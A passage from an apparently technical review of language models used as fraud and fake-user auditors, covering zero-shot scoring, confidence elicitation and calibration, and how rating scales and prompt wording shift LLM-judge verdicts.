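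Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same three models on labelled transactions from CCFRAUD and IEEE-CIS, and concluded that fine-tuning doesn't consistently beat retrieval. But they compared fine-tuned models that answered yes or no with models that had retrieved cases and used the 5-point score. When both answer yes or no, the fine-tuned models have the higher MCC in all six comparisons. For GPT-OSS-20B on CCFRAUD, for example, MCC was 0.58 after fine-tuning and 0.37 with retrieval.

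### Film titles and field codes

Llama 3 did much better than this on lists of films, news stories or clothes, partly because SemanticShield's filters had already cleared most genuine users. Those lists may also suit a language model better than payment records do. Its training text includes a great deal about *Alien* and *Casablanca*, including who tends to like them, but nothing useful about V14, which was produced by a mathematical transformation meant to hide the original data. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful field names might have improved their results on CCF and IEEE-CIS.

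Experiments outside fraud detection also suggest that names matter. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) found that language models predicted numerical quantities more accurately when the variables had their correct names than when the names were shuffled or came from an unrelated subject. In an older test of zero-shot classification on nine datasets, correct field names gave an AUROC 0.107 higher on average than altered ones. But *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that this gap alone doesn't prove that correct names help, because wrong names could mislead the model.

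The clearest evidence from payments comes from *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a small Llama model on billions of Visa transactions. The model did consistently and substantially better when the records contained merchants' names than when a fixed code replaced each name. With names, it could apply what it knew about one shop to another with a similar name, which codes do not allow.

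Readable names are not enough, however. Direct prompting failed on CCFRAUD, PaySim and the orders in the study by Lin and colleagues, even though all three used readable names. A list of films also lets the model compare each title with the others. With a single payment of $12, the model can't tell whether the amount is normal without information about what the customer usually spends.

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, tested this on 16,140 transactions from a live payment service, 5% of them fraudulent. They again used a 1-to-5 score with a cut-off of 4. When the prompt included only the current payment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 21.6 percentage points below that of CatBoost, a trained tree model. When the prompt also included up to 15 of the user's earlier transactions and a summary of their timing and amounts, but no fraud labels, Claude's detection rate was 5 points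 above CatBoost's and its precision was 0.9 points below.

One test replaced each user's history with a stranger's to check that the model was using its content. Among users with at least three earlier transactions, the share of payments flagged rose from 4.5% to 60.6%. So the model compares a payment with the user's earlier transactions, and a record that mixes two people's activity could produce many false alarms. For a platform that audits whole users, this result is more encouraging than the single-payment results.

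### Newer models and better-prepared records

Newer models than those in the 2025 study still have this problem. Dou and colleagues gave frontier models 10,000 Visa transactions, one in ten of which belonged to the target class, and asked for a score from 1 to 1,000. (Visa does not disclose how it defines that class.) Successive generations ranked the transactions better. GPT-6 Astra did best, and its scores, converted to a 0-to-1 scale, averaged 0.26 for the target class and 0.09 for the rest. But at the false alarm rate that Visa uses in practice, which is also confidential, all of these models had a detection rate of zero. The fine-tuned Llama model caught 38% of the target transactions on a larger test set.

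A ranking can have some value and still get a zero here, because when the permitted false alarm rate is very low, a few ordinary transactions with the highest scores can use it up before the program flags any target. A cut-off also doesn't carry over from one model to another, even on identical data. The median score was 0.965 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.02 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag most transactions with the first model and pass most of them with the second.

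In the SR-Fraud tests, newer releases sometimes did worse. Sonnet 5 had lower precision and a lower detection rate than Sonnet 4.6. A stricter reading of the scale can't easily explain this, because it would usually raise precision. GPT-5.6 was more precise than GPT-5.4 but caught far fewer frauds, which is consistent with a higher threshold for giving a 4. A platform therefore has to check its cut-off again when it upgrades its model.

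The best zero-shot result on financial records comes from *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which scored each bank customer as a whole for money-laundering risk. Ordinary code first did much of the arithmetic, computing totals and warning signs from regulators' guidelines, such as a cash deposit of $10,000 or more. Jev, a language model built to return the probability of "yes" to a question, then received these results with the customer's occupation, age and a short summary of activity. The score was the product of two such probabilities, one for the customer and one for the occupation.

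On synthetic data from Scotiabank, the score had an AUROC of 0.923, as good as a model trained on 1,000 labelled customers. Counting the warning signs gave 0.830. Replacing Jev with Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose model, gave 0.908, so most of the result doesn't depend on a specialised model. If analysts reviewed the 5% of customers with the highest scores, they would find about 49% of the high-risk customers. Since 2.8% of all customers were rated high risk, about 28% of those reviewed would be high risk.

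The labels are the bank's own risk ratings, not confirmed cases of money laundering, so the model may have done well partly because it weighs occupations and foreign transfers much as the bank does. When Yang and colleagues used the method to predict which real borrowers would have trouble repaying, AUROC was only 0.63 for one lender and 0.65 for another, although that task was also hard for trained models.

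JevRisk's scores also only rank customers and do not determine whom to flag. In one example, a teacher who received a small transfer from abroad scored 0.002, and an unemployed customer who sent out five times as much money as came in scored 0.041. This order matches the bank's ratings, but neither customer would have been flagged with a cut-off of 0.5.

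## Eleven models compared: what a stated confidence is worth

SemanticShield's untrained auditor writes a score from 1 to 5, while JevRisk uses the probability that a model assigns to "yes". None of the fraud and fake-user studies described so far compares written scores with token probabilities on the same records. The closest substitute is an experiment on ordinary text classification that Cook and Song published in November 2026.

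The experiment covered eleven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on five datasets. The models sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories, requests to a virtual assistant into 151, and newsgroup posts into 20. They also rated the sentiment of film reviews on five levels and decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. No model wrote any reasoning before its answer. The AUROC figures from this experiment measure how well confidence separates correct labels from incorrect ones.

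### Five ways to get a confidence

The invented user with seven famous films and *Harbour of Glass* can show how the methods work. Suppose a model has to label this user "genuine" or "fake" and chooses "fake". The numbers below are also invented.

1. For a stated percentage, the prompt requests a label and a percentage in a fixed format. The model writes "fake" and "90%", so its confidence is 0.90. Cook and Song tried the percentage both before and after the label.
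2. For verbal levels, the model picks one of five phrases, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". A program converts them to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. "Very confident" gives 0.80.
3. For repeated sampling, the program runs the same prompt ten times with some randomness in the output. It takes the most common label and uses that label's share of the readable answers. If eight of ten runs give "fake", the confidence is 0.80.
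4. A method known as P(True) adds a second prompt, which shows the model the task and the chosen label and asks whether the label is correct. The program reads the token probabilities of "True" and "False". If they are 0.60 and 0.20, the confidence is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.
5. For label probabilities, the program reads the token probabilities of the labels themselves. Suppose that "fake" has a probability of 0.56 and "genuine" 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other openings such as "The" or "Answer".

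The program ignores the other openings in the fifth method and rescales the two labels to add up to 1:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{fake})+P(\text{genuine})}=\frac{0.56}{0.56+0.24}=0.70.$$

Since the verdict is "fake", the genuineness score is 1 minus the confidence. The five methods give scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 for the same user and the same verdict. A strict cut-off of 0.15 would flag this user only if the score came from the stated percentage.

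Label probabilities are harder to compute when a label has several tokens. Suppose "genuine" is a single token with a probability of 0.50, and the second label, "manipulated", is produced as "manip" and "ulated". If "manip" has a probability of 0.30 and "ulated" then has a probability of 0.98, the probability of the whole word is 0.30 × 0.98, or 0.294. The two labels total 0.794, so the answer is "genuine" with a confidence of 0.50/0.794, or 0.63.

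The probability of a longer label is the product of more token probabilities, so some researchers correct for length by averaging the logarithms of those probabilities. For "manipulated" this gives the square root of 0.294, or 0.54, which is higher than the 0.50 for "genuine", so the verdict changes to "manipulated". The second fragment, "ulated", caused the change even though it carries no information about the user, because it is the only allowed way to continue "manip". Cook and Song propose counting only the points where the model has a choice. Here that gives "manipulated" 0.30 against 0.50 and restores the verdict "genuine".

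When Gemma 4 E4B answered in a structured format, full length correction cut its accuracy from 72% to 51%, while correction over the decision points alone left it at 71%. A platform can avoid most of this problem by choosing two labels that are each a single token for its model.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

The table shows averages over the five datasets and nine of the models, because Cook and Song left out the two small Llama 3.2 models. The first row gives the result of recording 100% confidence for every answer.

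| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, correct against incorrect | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Percentage, before the label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 | 0.241 |
| Percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Five levels, before the label | 0.721 | 0.606 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Five levels, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
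| Ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Label probabilities | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Label probabilities, length-corrected at decision points | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| Probabilities of letters standing for the labels | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

Verbal levels given after the label have the lowest ECE, but they are much worse than label probabilities at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. All methods that use token probabilities have an AUROC of at least 0.74, while all the others are below 0.66, a statistically significant gap.

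Accuracy barely depends on the method, with one exception. Replacing the labels with letters, such as A for "genuine" and B for "fake", lowers accuracy by several points but hardly affects the ranking.

The calibration figures are less impressive than they look. An ECE of 0.223 for label probabilities is only a modest improvement on the 0.276 that comes from claiming certainty every time. The Brier scores can also be checked against a very simple rival. A program that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset, would have an average Brier score of at most 0.724 × 0.276, or 0.20. No method in the table beats that. (The rival needs labelled data to find out the accuracy, and it can't rank anything.)

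Averages also hide large differences between models. With Qwen3.5 4B, AUROC was 0.531 for a stated percentage and 0.786 for label probabilities. With Gemma 4 E4B, the two figures were much closer, at 0.748 and 0.787. Label probabilities from Gemma 4 31B had an ECE of 0.192 when its error rate was 0.199, so nearly all its probabilities must have been close to 1. They still ranked its answers with an AUROC of 0.763, so a difference between, say, 0.999 and 0.98 can be informative even when both numbers are far too high.

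The much smaller Qwen3.5 9B had the best calibration. Its length-corrected label probabilities had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.793. Jev, the commercial model behind JevRisk, had similar results on the same datasets, with an ECE of 0.086 and an AUROC of 0.801.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated when they stated a confidence than when researchers read their token probabilities. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence tends to be too high. The new comparison suggests that the 2023 finding still holds for verbal confidence levels, but a platform that wants to find the answers most likely to be wrong should prefer token probabilities.

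### Why ten samples add so little

Repeated sampling was the most expensive method and ranked answers worst. Cook and Song point out that ten samples allow only steps of 10%. The setting that controls randomness, called temperature, probably did more damage. They used a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers even likelier. For two single-token labels, a label with probability $p$ comes up at temperature $T$ with probability

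$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2. A probability of 0.70 becomes 0.84, which fits the eight out of ten in the example. But 0.90 becomes 0.988, so all ten samples would agree 88% of the time, and 0.95 becomes 0.997, so they would agree 97% of the time. Sampling would usually assign both answers a confidence of 100% and lose the difference between their token probabilities. A higher temperature or many more samples might do better, but the experiment covers only one setting.

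### How a coarse scale can look calibrated

Suppose a model answers 40 easy cases and 60 hard ones, and gets 38 of the easy ones and 34 of the hard ones right, for a total of 72 out of 100. If it says "very confident" every time, the program records 0.80 for every answer. ECE is then 0.80 − 0.72, or 0.08, which looks good, but AUROC is only 0.50, as with the constant scores in the example of ten users.

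Now suppose the label probabilities are 0.99 for the easy cases and 0.91 for the hard ones. They average 0.94, so ECE is 0.22. But confidence now separates the two groups. Of the 2,016 (72 × 28) pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 988 and ties in 960, so AUROC is 0.73.

The first set of scores has a low ECE because "very confident" happens to stand for 80%, which is close to the model's accuracy. If the phrase stood for 95%, the same model would have an ECE of 0.23.

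Something like this may explain the results for verbal levels, although Cook and Song don't publish how often the models chose each level. They attribute the weaker ranking to the scale's low resolution. That can't be the main reason verbal levels do worse than label probabilities, since switching from five levels to a percentage raises AUROC by only about 0.02.

A coarse scale doesn't guarantee a low ECE either. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compared numerical scales on six larger models and found that ECE was slightly worse for every model on a scale from 0 to 5 than on one from 0 to 100. These results need some caution because some of the published figures are inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly gave 100 for 68% of its answers and was correct on 79% of those, while its overall accuracy was 78%. With those two accuracies so close, the AUROC can't be much above 0.6, but the paper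 reports 0.79.

### Unreadable answers

A stated confidence is also useless if the program can't find it in the model's answer. In Cook and Song's experiment, smaller models generally produced more unreadable answers. Among the Gemma models, the rate fell from 0.22% for the smallest, Gemma 4 E2B, to 0.01% for the 31-billion-parameter version. Some mid-sized Qwen models did not follow this pattern.

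These rates are low, but how a program handles failures can affect the scores. Cook and Song counted an unreadable label as wrong and an unreadable confidence as 100%. An auditor that did the same would treat an answer with an unreadable confidence as fully confident.

### Small models that are nearly always "95% sure"

Stated percentages often rank answers badly because a model gives almost the same number every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven models 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the readable confidences were 95 or higher. Two models never went below 50, although no model answered more than about three quarters of the questions correctly. AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.53 and 0.68 and depended on the few answers with confidences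 below the ceiling.

Cacioli also tried a scale with ten verbal classes, which made matters worse. Five of the seven models fell below 5% accuracy, from at least 59% with the numerical scale. The prompt told them to classify their confidence with no reasoning or explanation, and they seem to have done that instead of answering the trivia question. The five-level prompt that Cook and Song used had no such effect, so the problem does not apply to verbal scales in general.

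The study used one short prompt for each format and always took the model's most likely output. More detailed instructions might produce more varied confidence scores. Larger models' scores vary somewhat more, but they also cluster on a few values. In the tests by Dai and Wang, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

The model may still have useful information about its mistakes that its stated confidence does not show. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that 97.7% of Gemma 3 4B's stated confidences were at the ceiling on another set of trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for a measure of how evenly the model spread probability over possible first tokens of its answer, and 0.837 for a probe trained on its internal state.

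The same paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated samples, compared with 0.569 in the Cook and Song experiment. But the signal behind the 0.999 is the number of samples that were *correct*, which a platform could compute only if it had the answer key, and then it would not need a confidence score.

Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence that matched this count. The first attempt left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. Including the wrong answers raised it to 0.774, but the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia dropped by 7.5 points. Training can therefore improve stated confidence, but this method needs questions with known answers.

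### Higher confidence in its own answers

One cause of overconfidence is the way a chat model treats its own earlier output. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (June 2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. They showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation in one version and in the user's turn in the other.

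Confidence was higher for the model's "own" answer with all three methods, on average by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for verbal levels. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Flattery towards the user would produce the opposite result.

The experiment placed each of the four options in the conversation in turn as the answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and many were ones the model would not have chosen. The confidences for the four options should total 100%. They totalled between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Presenting an answer as the user's therefore reduces the overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

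Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend this presentation because it lowers ECE. But lowering every confidence by the same amount would also lower an overconfident model's ECE. They don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the change makes mistakes easier to find.

An auditor could apply the idea by presenting its verdict in a second prompt as someone else's opinion. The P(True) prompt in the Cook and Song experiment already does this by attributing the label to an annotator. A platform might also avoid the bias by requesting a genuineness score directly, since the model then rates the user and not its own verdict, but no experiment described here tests that.

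Instruction training worsens calibration more than the chat format does. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters, instruction training raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. But instruction training also improved accuracy by 3.7 points, and an auditor needs a model that follows instructions, so using the version from before that training is rarely an option.

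### What happens inside the model

Two studies looked for the source of inflated confidence in the models' internal states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They asked each model the same questions many times, recorded how often it was correct, and trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's internal state. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the actual rate at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

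Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's internal representation. If stated confidence drew on the model's information about its accuracy, the two directions should be similar. Their similarity was below 0.04, so they were almost at right angles. The model therefore had usable information about how likely it was to be correct, but its stated confidence depended mostly on something else.

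The relationship also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar, who found the two directions by a different method, compared a prompt that asked only for confidence with one that asked for both confidence and a solution. The similarity reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and −0.63 with the combined prompt. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading because they took their measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

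They then adjusted the internal state until the stated confidence matched the first probe's estimate. On maths problems, this cut ECE from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They took questions that two small models had answered wrongly with high confidence, and replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one. In some cases the model's confidence then fell. They compared the model's internal activity in the two versions and traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. The most important components were largely the same on three sets of questions, so the inflation doesn't seem to be specific to one topic.

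Suppressing ten of these components in Llama 3.2 3B lowered ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 on one dataset. A gentler adjustment left ECE at 0.063 but gave a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161). This suggests that the stronger intervention improved calibration partly by making the confidences more alike, which made them less useful for separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Both studies used small models and questions with known answers. A platform that can only exchange text with a model can't apply their corrections. It could still try asking for confidence in a separate prompt, but neither study tested judgments about users.

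### ConfidenceBench and the larger models

Many large commercial models don't expose their token probabilities, so a platform that uses them may have to rely on stated confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) reports how 15 such models did on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions tested spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact recall of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The prompt asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess.

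The table gives selected results. The last column is calculated from each model's accuracy and shows the Brier score the model would get if it always stated a confidence equal to that accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
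| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.749 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models beat the constant by a wide margin, so their stated confidence contains information about which answers are correct. They also did much better than the small models. But not every commercial model did this well. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse, even though it was among the newer models tested. Within each generation, larger models generally scored better than smaller ones. GPT-5 scored better with standard reasoning than with low, but high reasoning didn't improve its score further.

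ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different yardstick, the score of 0.1875 for random guesses with a confidence of 25%, and report that five models did worse than that. This is harsh on Claude Opus 4.1, whose confidence did beat a constant. A random guess among four options is wrong three quarters of the time, so its outcome is easier to predict than that of a model that is correct about two thirds of the time. The constant also changes the comparison with the human volunteer, whose score was marginally worse than those of the two best models. The volunteer answered fewer questions correctly, so the score owes more to well-placed confidence.

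The mixture of questions probably makes the task easier than auditing, because a model can score better by lowering its confidence whenever a question is obviously unanswerable. Fake and genuine histories have no such clear sign of difficulty. The models are also no longer the newest, and the test didn't use token probabilities, so it can't show whether these would have ranked the answers better.

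Some models often gave no usable answer. GPT-5 Nano had the highest rate, at 18.7%. Most failures across the test were refusals to quote copyrighted books. An auditor is unlikely to meet this problem, but it shows that a question's subject can matter as much as the answer format.

### From text labels to user histories

The Cook and Song experiment is only a rough guide to auditing. It used one prompt for each method and dataset, all in English, and none of its tasks involved finding a few fakes among thousands of genuine users. It also excluded written reasoning, which SemanticShield's auditor produces before its score. A model that has just written several sentences arguing that a user is fake might give the word "fake" a probability close to 1 even if the evidence is weak.

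A ceiling on an auditor's stated confidence would leave the platform with almost no choice of cut-off. Suppose the auditor answers "genuine" or "fake" and always gives its confidence as 95%. The genuineness score is then either 0.95 or 0.05, and every cut-off between those values flags the same users. In the earlier example of 10,100 users, 31% of the flagged users were fake. With such scores, the platform couldn't raise that share by lowering the cut-off, because a cut-off below 0.05 would flag nobody.

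Confidence scores can have a high AUROC for separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones and still not help the platform find the fakes among flagged users. Suppose the auditor in that example gives every pass a confidence of 0.95 and every flag 0.70. The AUROC is 0.97, because most correct verdicts are passes and most mistakes are false alarms. But all 290 flagged users have the same confidence, so the platform still can't tell the 90 fakes from the 200 genuine users. An evaluation for this purpose would have to measure how well confidence ranks the flagged users alone.

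## Rating scales and prompt wording: how the question changes the score

SemanticShield's auditor and the payment experiments both used scores from 1 to 5, but neither study compared that range with a longer one. In the closest test, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026), people and language models rated the same items, none of them user records, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100.

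### Twelve people, six models and three scales

The items came from six public benchmarks: STS-B (how similar two sentences are), ToxiGen (toxic language), MoralChoice (moral decisions), TruthfulQA (truthfulness), SummEval (summaries) and MT-Bench (chatbot answers). Twelve graduate students rated 25 items from each benchmark on all three scales. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B, all now superseded.

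The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is always higher than the other. If people give five items 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 while the models give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.83. The second measure was the average gap between the people's scores and the models' scores, as a share of the scale's length.

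| Scale | ICC, people against models | Average gap | ICC among people | ICC among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Overall, the model's scores agreed best with people's on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. The lead of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is small given the uncertainty, because with 150 items an ICC of 0.853 is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, although comparing scales on the same items is somewhat more precise. For MT-Bench, however, agreement was best on 0 to 10, and for STS-B it was best on 0 to 100.

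The weak result for the 0-to-10 scale may be partly due to the human raters. The models agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the others. But among the six male raters, the ICC fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The women's agreement with the models fell much less, from 0.831 to 0.805.

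Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so 3.7 out of 5 was a valid score. The experiment tested the range of the numbers, not the number of steps, so it doesn't show that five whole numbers are enough for an auditor. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found a small advantage for finer scales when ten newer models rated sentiment and toxicity. After conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, the average error per item was 0.44 points for the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales and 0.55 for the coarser 1-to-7 and −3-to-3 scales. Much of the difference came from toxicity ratings on the −3-to-3 scale, where the models may have taken zero to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic".

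The choice of scale matters more for how a platform can use the scores. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compared scoring formats across three judges and found that the format explained 97% to 99% of the variation in measures such as the number of score levels used. A format that produces many ties leaves few useful cut-offs, as does an auditor that always reports 95% confidence.

A cut-off can't simply be converted from one scale to another. When Li, Zhao and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to a common range, the average intraclass correlation between the same model's scores on the three scales was 0.95 for rating toxicity but 0.74 for rating chatbot answers. Judging a whole user history seems closer to rating chatbot answers, so cut-offs of 3 out of 5 and 60 out of 100 may select different users.

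### What agreement with people leaves out

An auditor can agree with human raters and still be bad at finding fakes. Whether a user is fake depends on who created the account and why, and a rater may not be able to tell that from the record. For example, a model that matched the judgments of people who label social media accounts would repeat their mistakes.

Agreement can also be high because nearly all users are genuine. Suppose people rate 10,000 genuine users and 100 fakes. The genuine users' scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and every fake gets a 1. A model matches these scores for every genuine user but gives every fake a 4. The ICC is 0.96, although the model has missed all the fakes.

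A model can also have a lower ICC and still find fakes just as well, for example if it scores everybody one point lower than people do and the cut-off is lowered by one point to match.

### Reversed numbers, reordered levels and letter grades

SemanticShield's top score means "most likely genuine", while the payment prompt's top score means "most likely fraud". In principle, a platform could use either scale and convert the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested such a conversion by keeping the descriptions of quality and reversing the numbers, so that 1, not 5, meant "excellent". They then converted the scores back, measured how much they disagreed with the original scores, and subtracted the disagreement between two runs of the original prompt.

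When Gemma 4 31B rated summaries twice with the same prompt, 97.7% of its scores matched, but only 80.8% matched when the scale was reversed. Reversing the scale made much less difference for GPT-5.4, where matches fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. The drop exceeded two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging the two directions slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, but doubled the cost. Asking about fraud instead of genuineness changes the words as well as the numbers, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

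Another test keeps 5 as the best score but lists the levels from 5 down to 1. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that on one benchmark this changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Replacing the numerals with letter grades changed 18.2% of GPT-4o's scores, and replacing them with Roman numerals changed 16.5%. The experiment did not subtract the effect of rerunning the same prompt, so these figures include some changes that would have happened anyway. Most of the changes were small, and GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose slightly with the descending order.

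These changes can push scores in a consistent direction. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated five score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in every position. A model with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. If an auditor's prompt lists "5: genuine" last, a model like Gemma may pass more users because of the order.

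The preference was usually weakest on scales with three or five levels and stronger on those with two or nine. An instruction to ignore the order hardly helped, and a step-by-step check reduced the preference by only 8%. Two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Averaging over different orders improved agreement with people for the strongly biased models, and using three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from using ten.

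### How much does a paraphrase matter?

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only a prompt's formatting could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Later work suggests that such differences are partly due to how researchers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a science test with 12 prompts. When a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model scored Gemma's written answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

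A stable average can hide many changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions from six benchmarks, and only 73% of the questions were answered consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 prompts. In an audit, each of the other 27% would be a user whose verdict depends on the prompt's wording.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how paraphrasing a prompt affects the answers of 25 models used as judges. Some paraphrases only replaced "factually correct" with "accurate", and the models had to choose from a fixed set of answers. Beyond the effect of rerunning a prompt, paraphrasing reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points for yes-or-no judgments of factual statements and by 18.1 points for 1-to-5 ratings of summaries. Grouping those ratings into "4 or 5" and "1 to 3" reduced the loss to 7.4 points, so most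 changes of score didn't cross that cut-off. On a real platform, the share that do will depend on how many users score close to it.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tests the task closest to auditing. A language model read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that changed on reruns alone. For three of the four main models, the rewrite that changed the most verdicts moved the policy's exceptions into a separate section at the front. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no changes beyond those from reruns.

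Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe", as intended. Both sets of figures may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases.

The evidence on written reasoning is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that gave an explanation before the verdict with judges that gave none. Without an explanation, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few strong ones such as DeepSeek-V3 were stable or slightly better. The experiment didn't test explanations written after the verdict. For a model that does no hidden reasoning, these should affect the score much as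 omitting the explanation does, since text written after the score can't influence it. The order may matter less for models that reason before producing a visible answer.

### An auditor's prompt, part by part

None of the fake-user or fraud experiments described here ran the same prompt with and without a role that presupposes an attacker. The strict and lenient safety policies are indirect evidence that a more suspicious prompt would lead the model to flag more users, but a role probably has a smaller effect than those policies because it sets no explicit threshold. There is direct evidence that other instructions can increase the number of users flagged, such as the instruction to add up weak signs in Zhao and Qi's bot detector.

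The effect of including **a description of normal users** in the prompt has not been tested directly either. Such a description often works as a list of exceptions, for example that families share accounts or that people buy gifts. The safety experiments suggest that even the position of such exceptions can change verdicts, so a platform should retest the prompt after moving them.

The evidence on defining each score comes from tasks other than judging whether behaviour is genuine. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt with a long one that defined every score and added principles, a procedure and examples. The long prompt raised agreement with people on toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect, but made no difference on sentiment. They changed all these features together, so the definitions may not have caused the improvement.

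More detail also made models stricter when they marked exam answers as correct or incorrect. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of errors in which a model accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. At roughly the average error rate, 21 errors in 600 answers, a model would wrongly reject about 10 answers instead of 4. An auditor that became stricter in the same way would wrongly flag more genuine users, even if its accuracy looked unchanged.

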